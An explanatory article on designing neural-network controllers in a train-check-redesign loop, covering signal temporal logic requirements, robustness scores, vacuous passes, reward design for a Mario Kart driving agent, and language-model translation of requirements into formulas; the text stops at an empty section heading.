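# Iterative design of black-box learned controllers with formal requirement checks after each training round

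## How the design loop works and why learned controllers need one

Iterative design with formal requirement checks is a method for developing learned controllers, such as the neural networks that steer some robots and vehicles. A controller is the rule that turns what a system observes into its next action. When that rule is a trained network, developers can find out whether it meets their requirements only by running it. So they train it, record its behaviour, check the recordings against the requirements, change the design and train again. The process is much like ordinary trial and error, except that the requirements are written as formulas and a program checks them.

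Sakano, Mockler and Chen (2025) at the University of Maryland built such a loop in *A Framework for Black-Box Controller Design to Automatically Satisfy Specifications*, training a network to drive in the Super Nintendo version of Mario Kart. The network is the controller. Its environment is everything it observes and acts on, which here means the kart, the track and the game's physics. (Control engineers call the physical part the plant.) The controller and environment form a closed loop because each action changes the environment, which then provides the next observation. Each drive produces a trace, the recorded sequence of states. The group records the kart's positions and times, then uses them to compute velocity, acceleration and heading. A requirement is a statement in ordinary language of what the controlled system must do or avoid, such as "stay on the track". A specification is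 that requirement written as a formula that a program can evaluate on a trace.

The group treats its network as a black box. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a black box as a system whose model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. For example, a regulator examining a company's proprietary car doesn't know its model. The Maryland designers have every weight of their network, but they could not tell from reading the weights whether the kart speeds. The survey notes that researchers can prove properties of small networks from their weights. Networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for those techniques. Huan (Mumu) Xu, who leads the work, therefore slightly overstated the problem when telling Maryland Today (*UMD Engineers Use AI to Give Super Mario a New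 Job*) that the old mathematics for showing a system safe no longer holds for AI.

### Classical and learned design

The standard classical controller is the PID controller, named for its proportional, integral and derivative terms. It is everywhere in industry: lecture slides from Lund University cite a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals and paper-making, in which 98% of the regulatory controllers used PID feedback. It computes its action u from the error e, the gap between the target and the measured value:

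u = Kp · e + Ki · (accumulated e) + Kd · (rate of change of e)

An engineer designs a PID controller by choosing three gains, Kp, Ki and Kd. The University of Maryland's teaching page *PID Design for a DC Motor* works through an example for a small electric motor. With Kp = 1.7 alone, the motor overshoots its target, settles too slowly and stays off target after a disturbance. An integral term removes a lasting error, so the next attempt adds Ki = 20, but the response is still slow. Raising the gains to Kp = 17 and Ki = 200 speeds it up but causes a large overshoot. Adding a derivative term with Kd = 0.15 reduces the overshoot to below 16%, and the motor settles in about 40 milliseconds. However, it now recovers too slowly from disturbances. Raising Ki to 600 fixes this, and the design then meets all its requirements.

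A learned controller comes about differently. In reinforcement learning, the controller acts in its environment, usually a simulated one, and collects a score from a reward function that the designer wrote. The training algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions which led to higher scores become more likely. The Maryland group uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between two steps. Several copies of the current controller run for a fixed number of timesteps, and the algorithm estimates each action's advantage A, meaning how much better the action turned out than the controller's usual result from that state. It then improves the network over several passes through this batch, maximising the average of

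min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where r is the new probability of the action divided by its old probability, and clip holds r inside the stated range. With ε = 0.2, once a good action has become 20% more likely, making it likelier still earns nothing more. This keeps one lucky batch from wrecking the controller. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random controller scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the change.

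That procedure does not use the requirements. PPO raises the reward, which is the designer's guess at a score that will produce the wanted behaviour. Sakano's (2025) slides for the framework paper list rewards for the kart passing checkpoints, driving fast, staying on the road and finishing quickly. Eight agents trained in parallel for 1,000,000 steps, which took roughly three and a half hours. The designers treat a levelling reward curve as a sign that the controller's decisions have become stable. But a flat curve is not evidence that the controller meets any particular requirement, and the slides show a trained agent driving off the road despite the off-road penalty.

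Sakano contrasts deductive design, in which an engineer picks PID gains that directly satisfy the requirements, with inductive design, in which a learned controller's performance becomes known only after it is built. The motor example suggests that this overstates how directly classical design works. Its gains were found "essentially by trial and error", and every attempt had to be simulated. But the engineer had an equation for the motor and three gains whose effects are known in advance. Too much overshoot, for example, points to the derivative term. The page's follow-up exercise for students uses the root locus method, which starts from the required overshoot and settling time and works back to the gains. Nothing comparable exists for a trained network. Even the small one that Schulman and colleagues used for their robot tasks has 4,096 weights between its two hidden layers alone, and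 nobody can say which of them to raise when the robot turns too sharply. Both kinds of engineer work in a loop, but the one with the network has far less help in getting from a failed requirement to a repair, and so depends much more on the quality of the check.

### One round of the loop

In outline the loop is short:

```
specs  = formalise(requirements)       # sentences in, formulas out
design = first reward function and training settings

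repeat until the budget is spent:
    controller = train(design, simulator)
    traces     = run(controller, environment, N times)
    report     = evaluate(specs, traces)     # a result for each formula
    if report meets the acceptance threshold:
        return controller, report
    design, specs = redesign(design, specs, report)

return "no acceptable controller found"
```

*SAFE-SMART* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025), a later Maryland paper whose revised version is called ROVER, makes regulators responsible for the requirements and the check, and designers responsible for the controller and its training. The regulators never need to see inside the network.

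Formalising translates written requirements into formulas. The rule that the kart must stay under 90 km/h becomes "always, speed < 90" in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a formal language for properties of measured signals over time. In the Maryland experiments, people translate the requirements by hand, and Sakano, An and colleagues list ambiguous translation as a weakness of their method.

Training takes a reward function, a simulator and training settings, and produces a controller. It does not use the requirement formulas. By contrast, *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds rules in linear temporal logic, a relative of STL, into PPO's optimisation. The Maryland slides give two reasons for keeping the formulas out of training: rewards fitted closely to a formula can make a controller brittle, and the people checking a black-box controller cannot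 always access its training.

To check the finished controller, the regulators run it many times (100 in the Maryland experiments), and a program evaluates every formula on every trace. The kart's controller draws its actions at random from the probabilities the network assigns, so 100 drives from the same start give 100 different traces. For each formula, the report lists the satisfaction rate, which is the share of traces that satisfy it, and the robustness, which measures how strongly a trace satisfies or violates it.

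The decision step compares this report with a threshold that people have chosen. If the controller falls short, the designers get the report and may reweight the reward function, train for longer or start over with another kind of model. The regulators may also revise a formula that turns out to specify the wrong requirement. For the kart, the share of drives within the speed limit rose from 30% to 83% after the designers raised the penalties for leaving the track and for speeding.

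Redesign is the least mechanical stage because the report shows how large a failure is but not its cause, which the designer has to judge. When Sakano presented the framework in 2025, the group had trained and checked a controller once but had not yet redesigned it. The slides list how to retune the reward and how to reconcile competing requirements as open questions.

### Three meanings of "formal"

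The word "formal" covers three different things in this field, and a reader who mixes them up will credit the loop with too much.

"Formal" can describe the language a requirement is written in. A formula in STL has one exact meaning, unlike "keep the speed low in turns", which can be read in many ways. Japan's National Institute of Informatics offers a version of this for manufacturing called "light-weight" formal methods, in which engineers write an exact description of the property they want but do not try to prove that the product has it.

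It can also describe the evaluation of recorded runs. Given a trace and a formula, a program computes whether the trace satisfies the formula, so no one has to judge a plot by eye. The result is exact and repeatable, but it applies only to that trace.

The third meaning is a proof that covers all possible runs, including those nobody has recorded. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic way to get one, model checking. It explores every possible execution of a discrete model of the system and either confirms the specification or returns a run that violates it. This requires a mathematical model of the whole system. The NII slides call it "heavy-weight" and note that such a model is costly for a car, and that engineers' existing simulation models seldom help with logical proof because they are mostly built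 for computing numbers.

The black-box loop states requirements in an exact language and evaluates them exactly, but it does not prove that the controller satisfies them. ROVER's terminology can obscure this, since it uses "verification" throughout and labels its two controllers "pre-verification" and "post-verification". Corso and colleagues reserve "formal verification" for proofs that a system is safe under all disturbances, and use "validation" for testing a system in simulation. By that usage, the Maryland check is validation against formal requirements. ROVER's conclusion is more careful, presenting the work as a step toward formal verification and acknowledging that the method does not yet address coverage or rare events.

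A failed check is also more conclusive than a passed one. A single trace in which the kart exceeds 90 km/h refutes the requirement "always below 90". After a hundred traces without a violation, the next one could still exceed the limit, and the kart drove all hundred on the same empty track.

### Where the loop came from

Engineers used this design loop before their controllers were neural networks. In model-based design, the usual practice for car and aircraft controllers, a designer models the plant, adds a controller, simulates the two together and retunes the controller until the traces look right. Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2013), in *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, identified the way designers judged the traces as the weak point, because industrial requirements were phrases like "better fuel-efficiency" and designers compared the traces with them by eye.

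Their remedy was to extract exact requirements from the system itself. An engineer supplies a template with blanks, such as "the signal settles within __ milliseconds". A program fills the blanks with the tightest values that all recorded traces satisfy. A second program then searches for an input that makes the system violate the resulting formula. Each such input adds a trace to the collection, and the first program fills the blanks again. The procedure stops when the search finds no violation. In an example from the slides *Mining Requirements from Closed Loop Control Models*, by Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues, the settling time starts at 5 milliseconds, rises to 5.3 after the first counterexamples and ends at 6.3.

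On an experimental engine model with more than 4,000 blocks, the method exposed a bug, which was more useful than documentation. The method stopped after four iterations with a settling time equal to the length of the simulation, which meant that the signal did not settle during the run. The control designer confirmed the bug and traced it to a wrong value in a look-up table.

Requirement mining changes the formula while keeping the controller fixed, whereas the Maryland loop mostly keeps the formula fixed and changes the controller. Both derive from counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a technique for generating programs. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) describes the technique as an exchange between a learner and an oracle, typically a verification engine. The learner proposes a candidate program, and the oracle either accepts it or returns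 a counterexample, which the learner uses to build its next proposal. If there are infinitely many candidates, this process is not guaranteed to end. Jha and Seshia also helped write TeLEx, the program that evaluates the traces in the Maryland loop.

The Maryland oracle is weaker, however, than the one in Jha and Seshia's theory, which answers correctly and can recognise a correct program when the learner produces it. Jin and colleagues already had to give up that guarantee, because no algorithm can always decide whether a violating input exists for general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. They accepted a requirement when their search found no violation of it after extensive simulation. The kart experiment does not search for violations and evaluates only the behaviour that occurs in its hundred drives.

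## Writing requirements that a computer can check

The hundred drives and the formulas both limit what the Maryland check can find. The group has to write the formulas before any drive can pass or fail, and it writes them in signal temporal logic (STL). Manganaris and colleagues describe STL as an extension of linear temporal logic in which each basic statement compares a number with a threshold and each statement about time specifies a time interval.

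### The grammar of STL

Every STL formula has one of the forms below, where φ and ψ stand for smaller formulas, so formulas can nest to any depth.

```
h(x) > 0               a predicate on the current state x
not φ,  φ and ψ,  φ or ψ,  φ implies ψ
always[a,b] φ          φ holds throughout the interval
eventually[a,b] φ      φ holds at least once in the interval
φ until[a,b] ψ         ψ holds at some point in the interval,
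                       and φ holds up to that point
```

A predicate is a statement about a single moment, such as "speed < 90", for which h is 90 − speed. Research papers usually shorten the three temporal operators to G ("globally"), F ("finally") and U. An operator without an interval covers the rest of the trace. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first moment.

Intervals count from the moment the program evaluates the operator, not from the start of the run. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) gave language models the requirement that a vehicle's parking planner must become active within 2 seconds whenever the vehicle reaches the parking zone. The correct formula is "always (in zone implies eventually[0,2] planner active)", which counts the two seconds from each arrival. A small model first wrote "always[0,2] (in zone implies planner active)",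 which covers only the first two seconds of the drive. A car that takes a minute to reach the zone satisfies that formula whatever the planner does.

The until operator appears in a Maryland rule against accelerating too early out of a turn. Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, write it as

always (turn rate > 1 implies (not accelerating until turn rate < 0.04))

Suppose the turn rate goes 1.2, 0.6, 0.03 and the kart accelerates at the third step. Whether the drive passes depends on which definition of "until" the program uses. The definition in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) requires the first condition to hold even at the step where the second becomes true, so the drive fails. The definition in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei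 and colleagues, 2025) requires the first condition to hold only before that step, so the drive passes.

### Robustness by hand

The definition of robustness follows the grammar, so a program can compute the value for a long formula from the values for its parts. For a trace recorded in discrete steps, with ρ(φ, t) as the robustness of φ at step t, Fushimi and colleagues give rules equivalent to these:

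```
ρ(h(x) > 0, t)           =  h(x) at step t
ρ(not φ, t)              =  −ρ(φ, t)
ρ(φ and ψ, t)            =  min( ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) )
ρ(φ or ψ, t)             =  max( ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) )
ρ(always[a,b] φ, t)      =  min of ρ(φ, s) for s from t+a to t+b
ρ(eventually[a,b] φ, t)  =  max of ρ(φ, s) for s from t+a to t+b
ρ(φ until[a,b] ψ, t)     =  max, for s from t+a to t+b, of
                            min( ρ(ψ, s), min of ρ(φ, r) for r from t to s )
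```

"φ implies ψ" means "not φ, or ψ", so its robustness is max(−ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t)).

If a kart's recorded speeds are 70, 85, 92 and 88 km/h and the rule is "always, speed < 90", the margins, 90 − speed, are 20, 5, −2 and 2. "Always" takes the smallest margin, so the robustness is −2, which means the kart broke the limit by at most 2 km/h. For the rule "eventually, speed < 90", the program would take the largest margin, 20. Each value depends on a single reading. A drive at a constant 92 km/h would also score −2 on the "always" rule, because robustness measures how far the kart went over the limit, not for how long.

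The Maryland rule for staying on the track has a recovery window:

always (off track implies eventually[0,60] on track)

This requirement is easy to work by hand if the window is only 2 steps long and the trace records the kart's distance inside the edge of the track, in metres, with negative numbers for the grass. At each step the program compares the current distance (the negated robustness of "off track") with the largest distance in the window (the robustness of "eventually on track") and keeps the larger. The window includes the current step, so the largest distance in the window is never smaller than the current distance.

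| Step | Distance inside the edge | Value with a 2-step window | Value with a 1-step window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

"Always" then takes the smallest value in the column. With the 2-step window that value is 1, so the drive passes, because the kart leaves the track at step 2 and is back at step 4, the last step the window allows. With the 1-step window it is −1, and the drive fails. The last windows run past the end of the recording, so the table uses only the recorded steps. If a kart leaves the track just before the recording stops, it has neither kept nor broken the rule yet, and whoever sets up the check has to decide how to score that case.

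In words, the Maryland rule requires the kart to stay on the track and, if it leaves, to return within 60 steps, but the formula contains only the second requirement. A kart could satisfy the formula for the whole race by repeatedly spending 60 steps on the grass and then touching the track for one step. The group's rule for a small wheeled robot avoids this problem. After a sharp turn, the robot must reach a gentle turning rate within 50 steps and then hold it for at least 5 steps, which the formula expresses with an "always" nested inside the "eventually".

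The real kart traces record the type of surface, not a distance, so the track rule gives only two robustness values. The averages that Sakano and colleagues report imply that every passing drive scored about 1 and every failing drive −19. A kart that returned one step late therefore got the same score as one that never returned. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) describes the same difficulty for programs that search for violations, which have little guidance about where to look next if the robustness can only be 0 or 1. On one test problem, the search succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts with a version of the logic that also takes account of timing, but never with ordinary STL.

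### Formulas with blanks

Engineers often know the form of a requirement before they know its numbers. Parametric STL lets them write the formula and leave some thresholds or times blank, like the settling time that Jin and colleagues filled in from traces. Dang (2023), in *Formal Design of Cyber-Physical Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, gives the example "always[0,τ] (size of y < s)", which means that the size of the signal y stays below s for τ seconds, with both τ and s left blank. A second example requires the system to settle within one unspecified time after a disturbance and then stay settled for another.

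With two blanks, there may be no single tightest answer. For the four speeds from before and the template "always[0,τ] (speed < s)", any s above 85 works if τ covers only the first two readings, but s must exceed 92 if τ covers all four. A longer period requires a looser limit. The boundary between the combinations that hold and those that fail is a Pareto front, a line along which neither value can improve without worsening the other. Dang compares controllers by how much of the range of possible values lies on the valid side of this line. For a neural network that imitates an older controller, this gives a finer measure than a pass or fail at one chosen setting.

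### Passing because the rule never applied

A trace can satisfy any rule of the form "if A then B" by keeping A false throughout, which is called vacuous satisfaction. This works because the rule's robustness is the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B). A kart parked on the starting line passes all three Maryland kart rules, since it never speeds, leaves the track or begins a sharp turn. Only the reward function discourages this solution, by penalising standing still.

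Vacuous passes, where a requirement is met only because it never applied, can greatly inflate a satisfaction rate. In a simulation by Müller and colleagues, ships trained on random traffic complied with the collision rules in 95.7% of test scenarios. But the rules applied in only 21% of those scenarios, and where they did, the ships complied 78.3% of the time.

Ferrère and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019 called interface-aware STL. The person writing the rule marks some variables as inputs, which the environment sets, and others as outputs, which the system sets. A program then computes two further numbers, which *RTAMT* (2020), a paper on software for monitoring robustness, defines by changing only the treatment of predicates:

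- For output robustness, the program replaces the margin of every predicate that involves no outputs with plus or minus infinity, depending on its sign. The inputs still determine whether the rule applies, but they no longer contribute a margin.
- For input vacuity, the program keeps the margins of predicates about inputs alone and sets all others to 0. The result is positive only if the inputs satisfy the rule by themselves.

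A later paper on the same software, *RTAMT* (2025), works through four runs of a system that must answer each request (the input) with a grant (the output).

| Run | Robustness | Output robustness | Input vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, then grant | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| No request | 1 | +∞ | 1 |
| Request, grant signal too low | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Weak request, grant signal too low | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The run without a request has an ordinary robustness of 1, but its output robustness is infinite, which shows that it satisfies the requirement only vacuously. Ordinary robustness is also misleading for the last run, though less obviously. The request signal only just crossed the threshold, so the smallest change that would rescue the run is to weaken the request by 1, and ordinary robustness is therefore −1. But the system has no control over its requests, so a designer needs to know how far the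 grant signal falls short with the input held fixed, which is 2.

Splitting a requirement into inputs and outputs takes judgement. Müller and colleagues treat everything in the "if" part as input, which suits a rule about one ship meeting another. But in the kart's track rule, the "if" part is "off the track", and the controller itself puts the kart there. The best possible drive never leaves the track, so it satisfies this rule vacuously, because the "if" part is never true. A vacuous pass is therefore not necessarily bad, but a report should list such passes separately.

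### Margins on different scales

The robustness of two conditions joined by "and" is the smaller of their margins, and for "or" it is the larger, even when the margins have different units. *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017) uses the rule "always (speed < 120 and engine speed < 4780)" as an example. Suppose the car is doing 100 km/h with the engine at 4,700 revolutions per minute. The margins are 20 and 80, so the robustness is 20 and comes from the speed, even though the engine is within 2% of its limit and the speed is 17% below its limit. The speed margin masks the engine margin, so a search that tries to lower robustness will tend to look only for speeding.

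Changing the unit alone can reverse this. In revolutions per second, the engine's margin is 1.3, so it now masks the speed's margin. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) calls this the scale problem and notes that it makes a search's efficiency depend on the units of measurement. The choice of unit does not affect whether a trace passes, because it never changes the sign of a margin.

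The usual remedy is to rescale the predicates before combining them. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) scales by the range of whichever part of the rule determined the robustness value, because dividing everything by one common range can make a comfortable pass look narrow. The paper considers the rule "speed below 50 for the first 10 seconds, or engine speed above 2,700 at some point in the first 30", and a run with a robustness of 45. The speed margin can never exceed 50, so if the 45 came from the speed, the run passed about as comfortably as it could have. Dividing by 50 gives 0.9, whereas dividing by 2,100, the largest possible engine speed margin, gives about 0.02.

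Müller and colleagues convert every margin into time instead. They divide distances by the ship's maximum speed, angles by its maximum turning rate, and speed differences by its maximum acceleration. Each margin then approximates how long the ships would need, in the worst case, to break or meet the condition. This gives the margins a physical meaning but requires knowing the system's limits.

The same problem arises when readers compare robustness values from separate formulas, which no operator combines. Sakano and colleagues acknowledge that robustness is not calibrated across formulas and say they interpret it rule by rule, but two parts of their method do not fit well with this. They use the same bands for violations of all three kart rules: severe below −10, moderate from −10 to −5 and mild above −5. By that standard every failure of the track rule is severe, at −19, and every recorded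 failure of the turning rule is mild, at −2.14 or better, though the two numbers have no common unit. They also define an overall safety score that multiplies each rule's robustness measures by an importance weight and adds up the results. Because the weights must convert between units as well as express importance, a regulator who sets them by importance alone will get a score that mostly reflects whichever rule has the biggest numbers.

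### Rules that cannot all be met

Rules that are sensible individually can be impossible to satisfy together. Under the international collision regulations, a ship that is being overtaken must hold its course and speed, while a ship that has to give way in a crossing must turn noticeably. Only one of these duties applies to a ship at a time when two ships meet, but with three ships, one can have both duties at once and must break a rule. Müller and colleagues limit their scenarios to two ships for this reason.

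Robustness does not reveal such a conflict directly. If one rule allows a course change of at most 5 degrees and another requires at least 20, the margins for a change of c degrees are 5 − c and c − 20. The combined robustness is the smaller of the two, which is greatest at c = 12.5, where both equal −7.5. No controller can do better, but a designer who sees −7.5 might conclude that the controller needs more training. A controller that maximises the combined robustness will turn by 12.5 degrees and break both rules. A human captain would more likely decide which rule matters more and obey that one. The specification can express this choice only if it ranks the rules or includes exceptions to them.

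### From sentences to formulas

These problems arise even when a formula means what its author intended. Translating a sentence into such a formula is a separate difficulty, partly because a sentence can have more than one meaning. Fushimi and colleagues give the example "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". A robot may drive through A on its way to B if "while avoiding A" applies only to reaching C, but not if it applies to the whole sentence. Their program keeps every plausible grammatical reading, turns each into a formula, merges duplicates and returns a ranked list. The user can then compare the routes that each formula would allow.

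The Maryland group's rules are short and the people who translate them know STL, but the track formula still omits half of the sentence it translates. The turning rule may also contain an error. It applies when the turn rate exceeds 1, but a heading's rate of change is negative in one of the two directions. Unless the group recorded the absolute value of the rate, the formula ignores every sharp turn in that direction. The corresponding rule for the robot uses the absolute value.

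Sakano and colleagues suggest language models as a way to standardise the translation. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RESTL*, trained one for the purpose. They started with LLaMA 3-8B, a fairly small open model, and fine-tuned it on pairs of sentences and formulas. They then trained four further models to score its output, each on a different quality:

- whether the formula contains the right predicates
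- whether its meaning, put back into stock English phrases, resembles the original sentence
- whether its length is close to that of the reference formula
- how much of its text matches the reference

Finally, they used PPO, the same algorithm that trains the kart, to train the translator to maximise a weighted sum of the four scores. Accuracy, based on exact matches with the reference formulas, rose from 49.56% after fine-tuning alone to 68.38% on one test set, and from 28.50% to 59.85% on another. GPT-4 scored 47.33% and 22.62% on the same sets.

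The remaining errors can change a requirement's meaning. In 100 of RESTL's formulas, Fang and colleagues counted 18 errors in numbers, 15 in operators and 6 in predicates, as well as 14 cases of redundancy. In one of their examples, the model before reinforcement learning wrote "eventually" instead of "always" for a signal that "remains less than 0.3" for a period.

Newer systems do better, though the size of the improvement depends on the scoring method. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model half the size of RESTL's and reports 81.43% on the test set where RESTL got 59.85%. The RESTL figure is identical to the one in the original RESTL paper, which used token matching. *ReasonSTL* compares the structure of formulas and ignores differences in order, so some of the gap may come from the scoring. A harder test uses realistic units, so a translator has to turn "half an hour"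 into 1,800 seconds and 10,000 feet into 3,048 metres. *ReasonSTL* lets its model call small programs for this arithmetic. The full system got 51% of the English requirements right, while Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model, got 26%. When people judged a sample of 100 formulas by meaning instead, both systems scored 53%, because automatic matching had marked many correct formulas as wrong.

Ye and Yin argue that better translators alone will not solve this, because a sentence may not contain everything its author meant. Their system, from September 2026, translates in a loop. A language model writes a formula, and a second component describes that formula in plain English. The second component never sees the original sentence, so its description cannot hide a mistake by repeating what the user wrote. The user compares the description with what they wanted and either accepts it or says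 what is wrong, for up to ten rounds.

On 500 requirements written by experts, the best model was right 89.0% of the time on its first attempt, and the loop raised this to 99.2%. Much of the gain came from the corrections themselves. When Ye and Yin replaced them with a bare instruction to try again, another strong model reached 88.0% instead of 98.0%. The 99.2% counts formulas that an automated judge accepted in place of a user, and experts who audited 634 accepted formulas found 5 of them wrong. The judge also had a reliable statement of what the user wanted, while real users may be less sure what they want. In sessions with real people, the four largest models produced a formula that the participant accepted in 154 of 160 cases.

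### How a wrong formula goes unnoticed

Only five of the 634 formulas were wrong, but later steps in the loop are unlikely to catch them. Suppose someone translates "the speed must stay below 90" with "eventually" instead of "always". Training doesn't use the formula, and in the check, a drive with speeds of 70, 85, 92 and 88 passes with a robustness of 20 instead of failing with −2. The designer sees a comfortable margin and works on something else. A search for violations would find none, because the kart would have to stay at 90 or above for the whole drive. Even a proof would only establish that the kart is below 90 at some point, which is true of any kart that starts from rest.

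A formula that is too strict is easier to catch than one that is too weak. When good drives fail, someone looks into the failures and the regulators can revise the formula, but people seldom investigate a pass. Ye and Yin measured a version of this problem in their own loop by making the judge wrongly accept 10% of bad formulas. For one mid-sized model, the share of accepted formulas rose to 92.0%, while the share that were correct fell from 76.0% to 62.5%.

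One way to catch mistakes in a formula is to read it back in plain English. Another, which takes almost no effort, is to run it on a few short invented traces before training starts, including some that should clearly fail. The four speeds above would expose the wrong operator, and a made-up drive that spends 60 steps on the grass for every step on the track would have exposed the gap in the Maryland rule.

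## Training a controller and the gap between reward and requirement

Training in the Maryland loop follows only the reward, so a round can go wrong in two ways even when every formula is correct. The reward may be highest for behaviour that breaks the requirement, or training may end before the controller learns the behaviour with the highest reward. These problems need different repairs, but a failed check can look the same in both cases.

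### Luck in training

A training round produces one network. The network starts with random weights, the controller tries actions at random, and training stops when the budget of steps runs out. Changing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, can turn a success into a failure. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) reports five PPO runs on each of seven sizes of a grid world where an agent must pick up a key and open a door. A quick success scores close to 1 and a failure scores 0. On the 7×7 grid the average was 0.97, so every run succeeded. On the 6×6 grid, which should be easier, the average was 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.39, which fits one success and four failures.

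A designer who trains only once with each reward function therefore cannot tell a bad reward from a bad seed. Sakano and colleagues report one controller from before each redesign and one from after it, and their significance tests compare 100 runs of each. The tests show that the two controllers behave differently, but not that the new reward would produce the better one again. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) uses a stricter protocol, training each method with six seeds, testing every resulting controller on the same 1,000 held-out starting conditions, and reporting the spread across seeds. For the kart, six seeds would take about 21 hours of training instead of three and a half.

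### How leaving the track can pay

Even with unlimited training and no bad luck, the controller would only maximise the reward. The terms of the kart's reward can conflict. Suppose the kart earns 50 points for reaching the next checkpoint, loses 0.1 for every step, and loses an extra 0.1 or 0.2 for every step on dirt. It can follow the road or take one of two cuts across the dirt.

| Route | Steps | Steps on dirt | Reward, dirt costs 0.1 | Reward, dirt costs 0.2 | Track formula |
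|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 300 | 0 | 20 | 20 | passes |
| Short cut | 240 | 25 | 23.5 | 21 | passes |
| Long cut | 180 | 80 | 24 | 16 | fails |

With the lower penalty, the long cut earns the most because the kart loses 8 points for driving on dirt but gains 12 from the time saved. It also breaks the track rule, because the kart stays off the road for more than 60 steps. Doubling the penalty makes the long cut the worst route, but the short cut then earns more than the road. The short cut satisfies the formula but not the sentence "stay on the track". The road becomes the best route only when the penalty exceeds 0.24. A differently shaped corner would need a different number, because leaving the track earns more whenever the time saved is worth more than the penalty.

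The table also counts all points equally, while PPO normally discounts later rewards. At a factor of 0.99 per step, the default in the software that trained the kart, 50 points are worth 8.2 after 180 steps and 2.5 after 300. If the dirt begins 50 steps into the long cut, that cut scores −6.9 and the road scores −7.1, so the cut is still better even at the doubled penalty.

The real kart behaved much like this. Sakano and colleagues describe its first controller as frequently "cutting across dirt". Only 8% of its drives satisfied the track formula, although 86% finished the lap in time. A road penalty set too low would explain that pattern, but the paper lists the reward's terms without their weights, so too little training could also be the cause. The problem with the speed limit was simpler, because the first reward had no term for it.

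### Continuing or starting afresh

After changing the reward, a designer can continue training the last controller or start again from random weights. Sakano and colleagues continued training in their second experiment, which used a small wheeled robot called TurtleBot3. They trained its controller for 500 episodes on the original reward and then for a few hundred more on the new one.

Continuing to train the old controller takes less compute and keeps skills that are still useful under the new reward, such as steering. But PPO learns only from actions that the current controller tries, and a kart that cuts nearly every corner seldom drives the stretch of road that earns more under the new reward. Starting afresh removes the habit of cutting corners, but it also discards everything the old controller did well and uses a new random seed, which can change the result by chance.

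Further training can also damage behaviour that already worked, because the same weights determine the controller's actions in every situation. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) studies this problem. It computes the robustness of the run from each starting state and aims to repair the starts that fail without losing those that pass. The satisfaction rate alone would miss such losses, because a controller that gains ten starts and loses ten others has the same rate as before.

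Continuing to train an existing controller also makes the effect of a new reward harder to judge. The TurtleBot's second version had both a new reward and more practice, and its makers describe the first version as "not well trained". Some of the improvement would probably have come from more episodes on the old reward. A designer could find out how much by training a copy of the old controller on that reward for the same number of extra episodes.

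### Using the specification as the reward

An obvious remedy when the reward and the requirement can diverge is to reward the controller for satisfying the formula. Aksaray and colleagues did this for STL in 2016, using Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues recount that Aksaray's group posed two versions of the problem, one maximising the probability of satisfying the formula and the other the expected robustness. In 2019 Balakrishnan and Deshmukh computed robustness over short stretches of a run, so that the controller received rewards during the run.

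The two goals of 2016 can favour different controllers. Suppose one kart passes the speed rule in 60% of drives with a margin of 20 km/h and fails the rest by 2 km/h. Its average robustness is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 2 = 11.2. A second kart passes every drive with a margin of 5 km/h, so its average is 5. Training on expected robustness would favour the first kart, even though it speeds in 40% of drives. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) avoids expected robustness as a goal for this reason. *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* (Meng and Fan, 2023) keeps it but caps the robustness of each run at 0.5, so margins above that don't raise the average. With the cap, the first kart averages −0.5 and the second 0.5.

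Most of the later work addresses two remaining difficulties. The first is that satisfaction depends on history. PPO and Q-learning normally rely on the current state to contain everything relevant to the next action and reward. It doesn't for a task such as "reach A, then B", because the right direction from the same spot depends on whether the robot has already been to A. The track rule has the same problem, since a kart on the grass may have 59 steps left to return or only one, which can't be determined from its position. Aksaray and colleagues added the recent part of the trace to the controller's input. The track rule requires about 60 past states, and longer time limits require more.

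The other difficulty is that the reward is sparse, meaning it gives the algorithm little information about which actions helped. A formula applies to the whole run, so the algorithm gets its value as one number at the end. Robustness can depend on a single reading, so a kart that peaks at 92 km/h when the limit is 90 km/h scores −2 however slowly it drives afterwards.

### Intermediate goals

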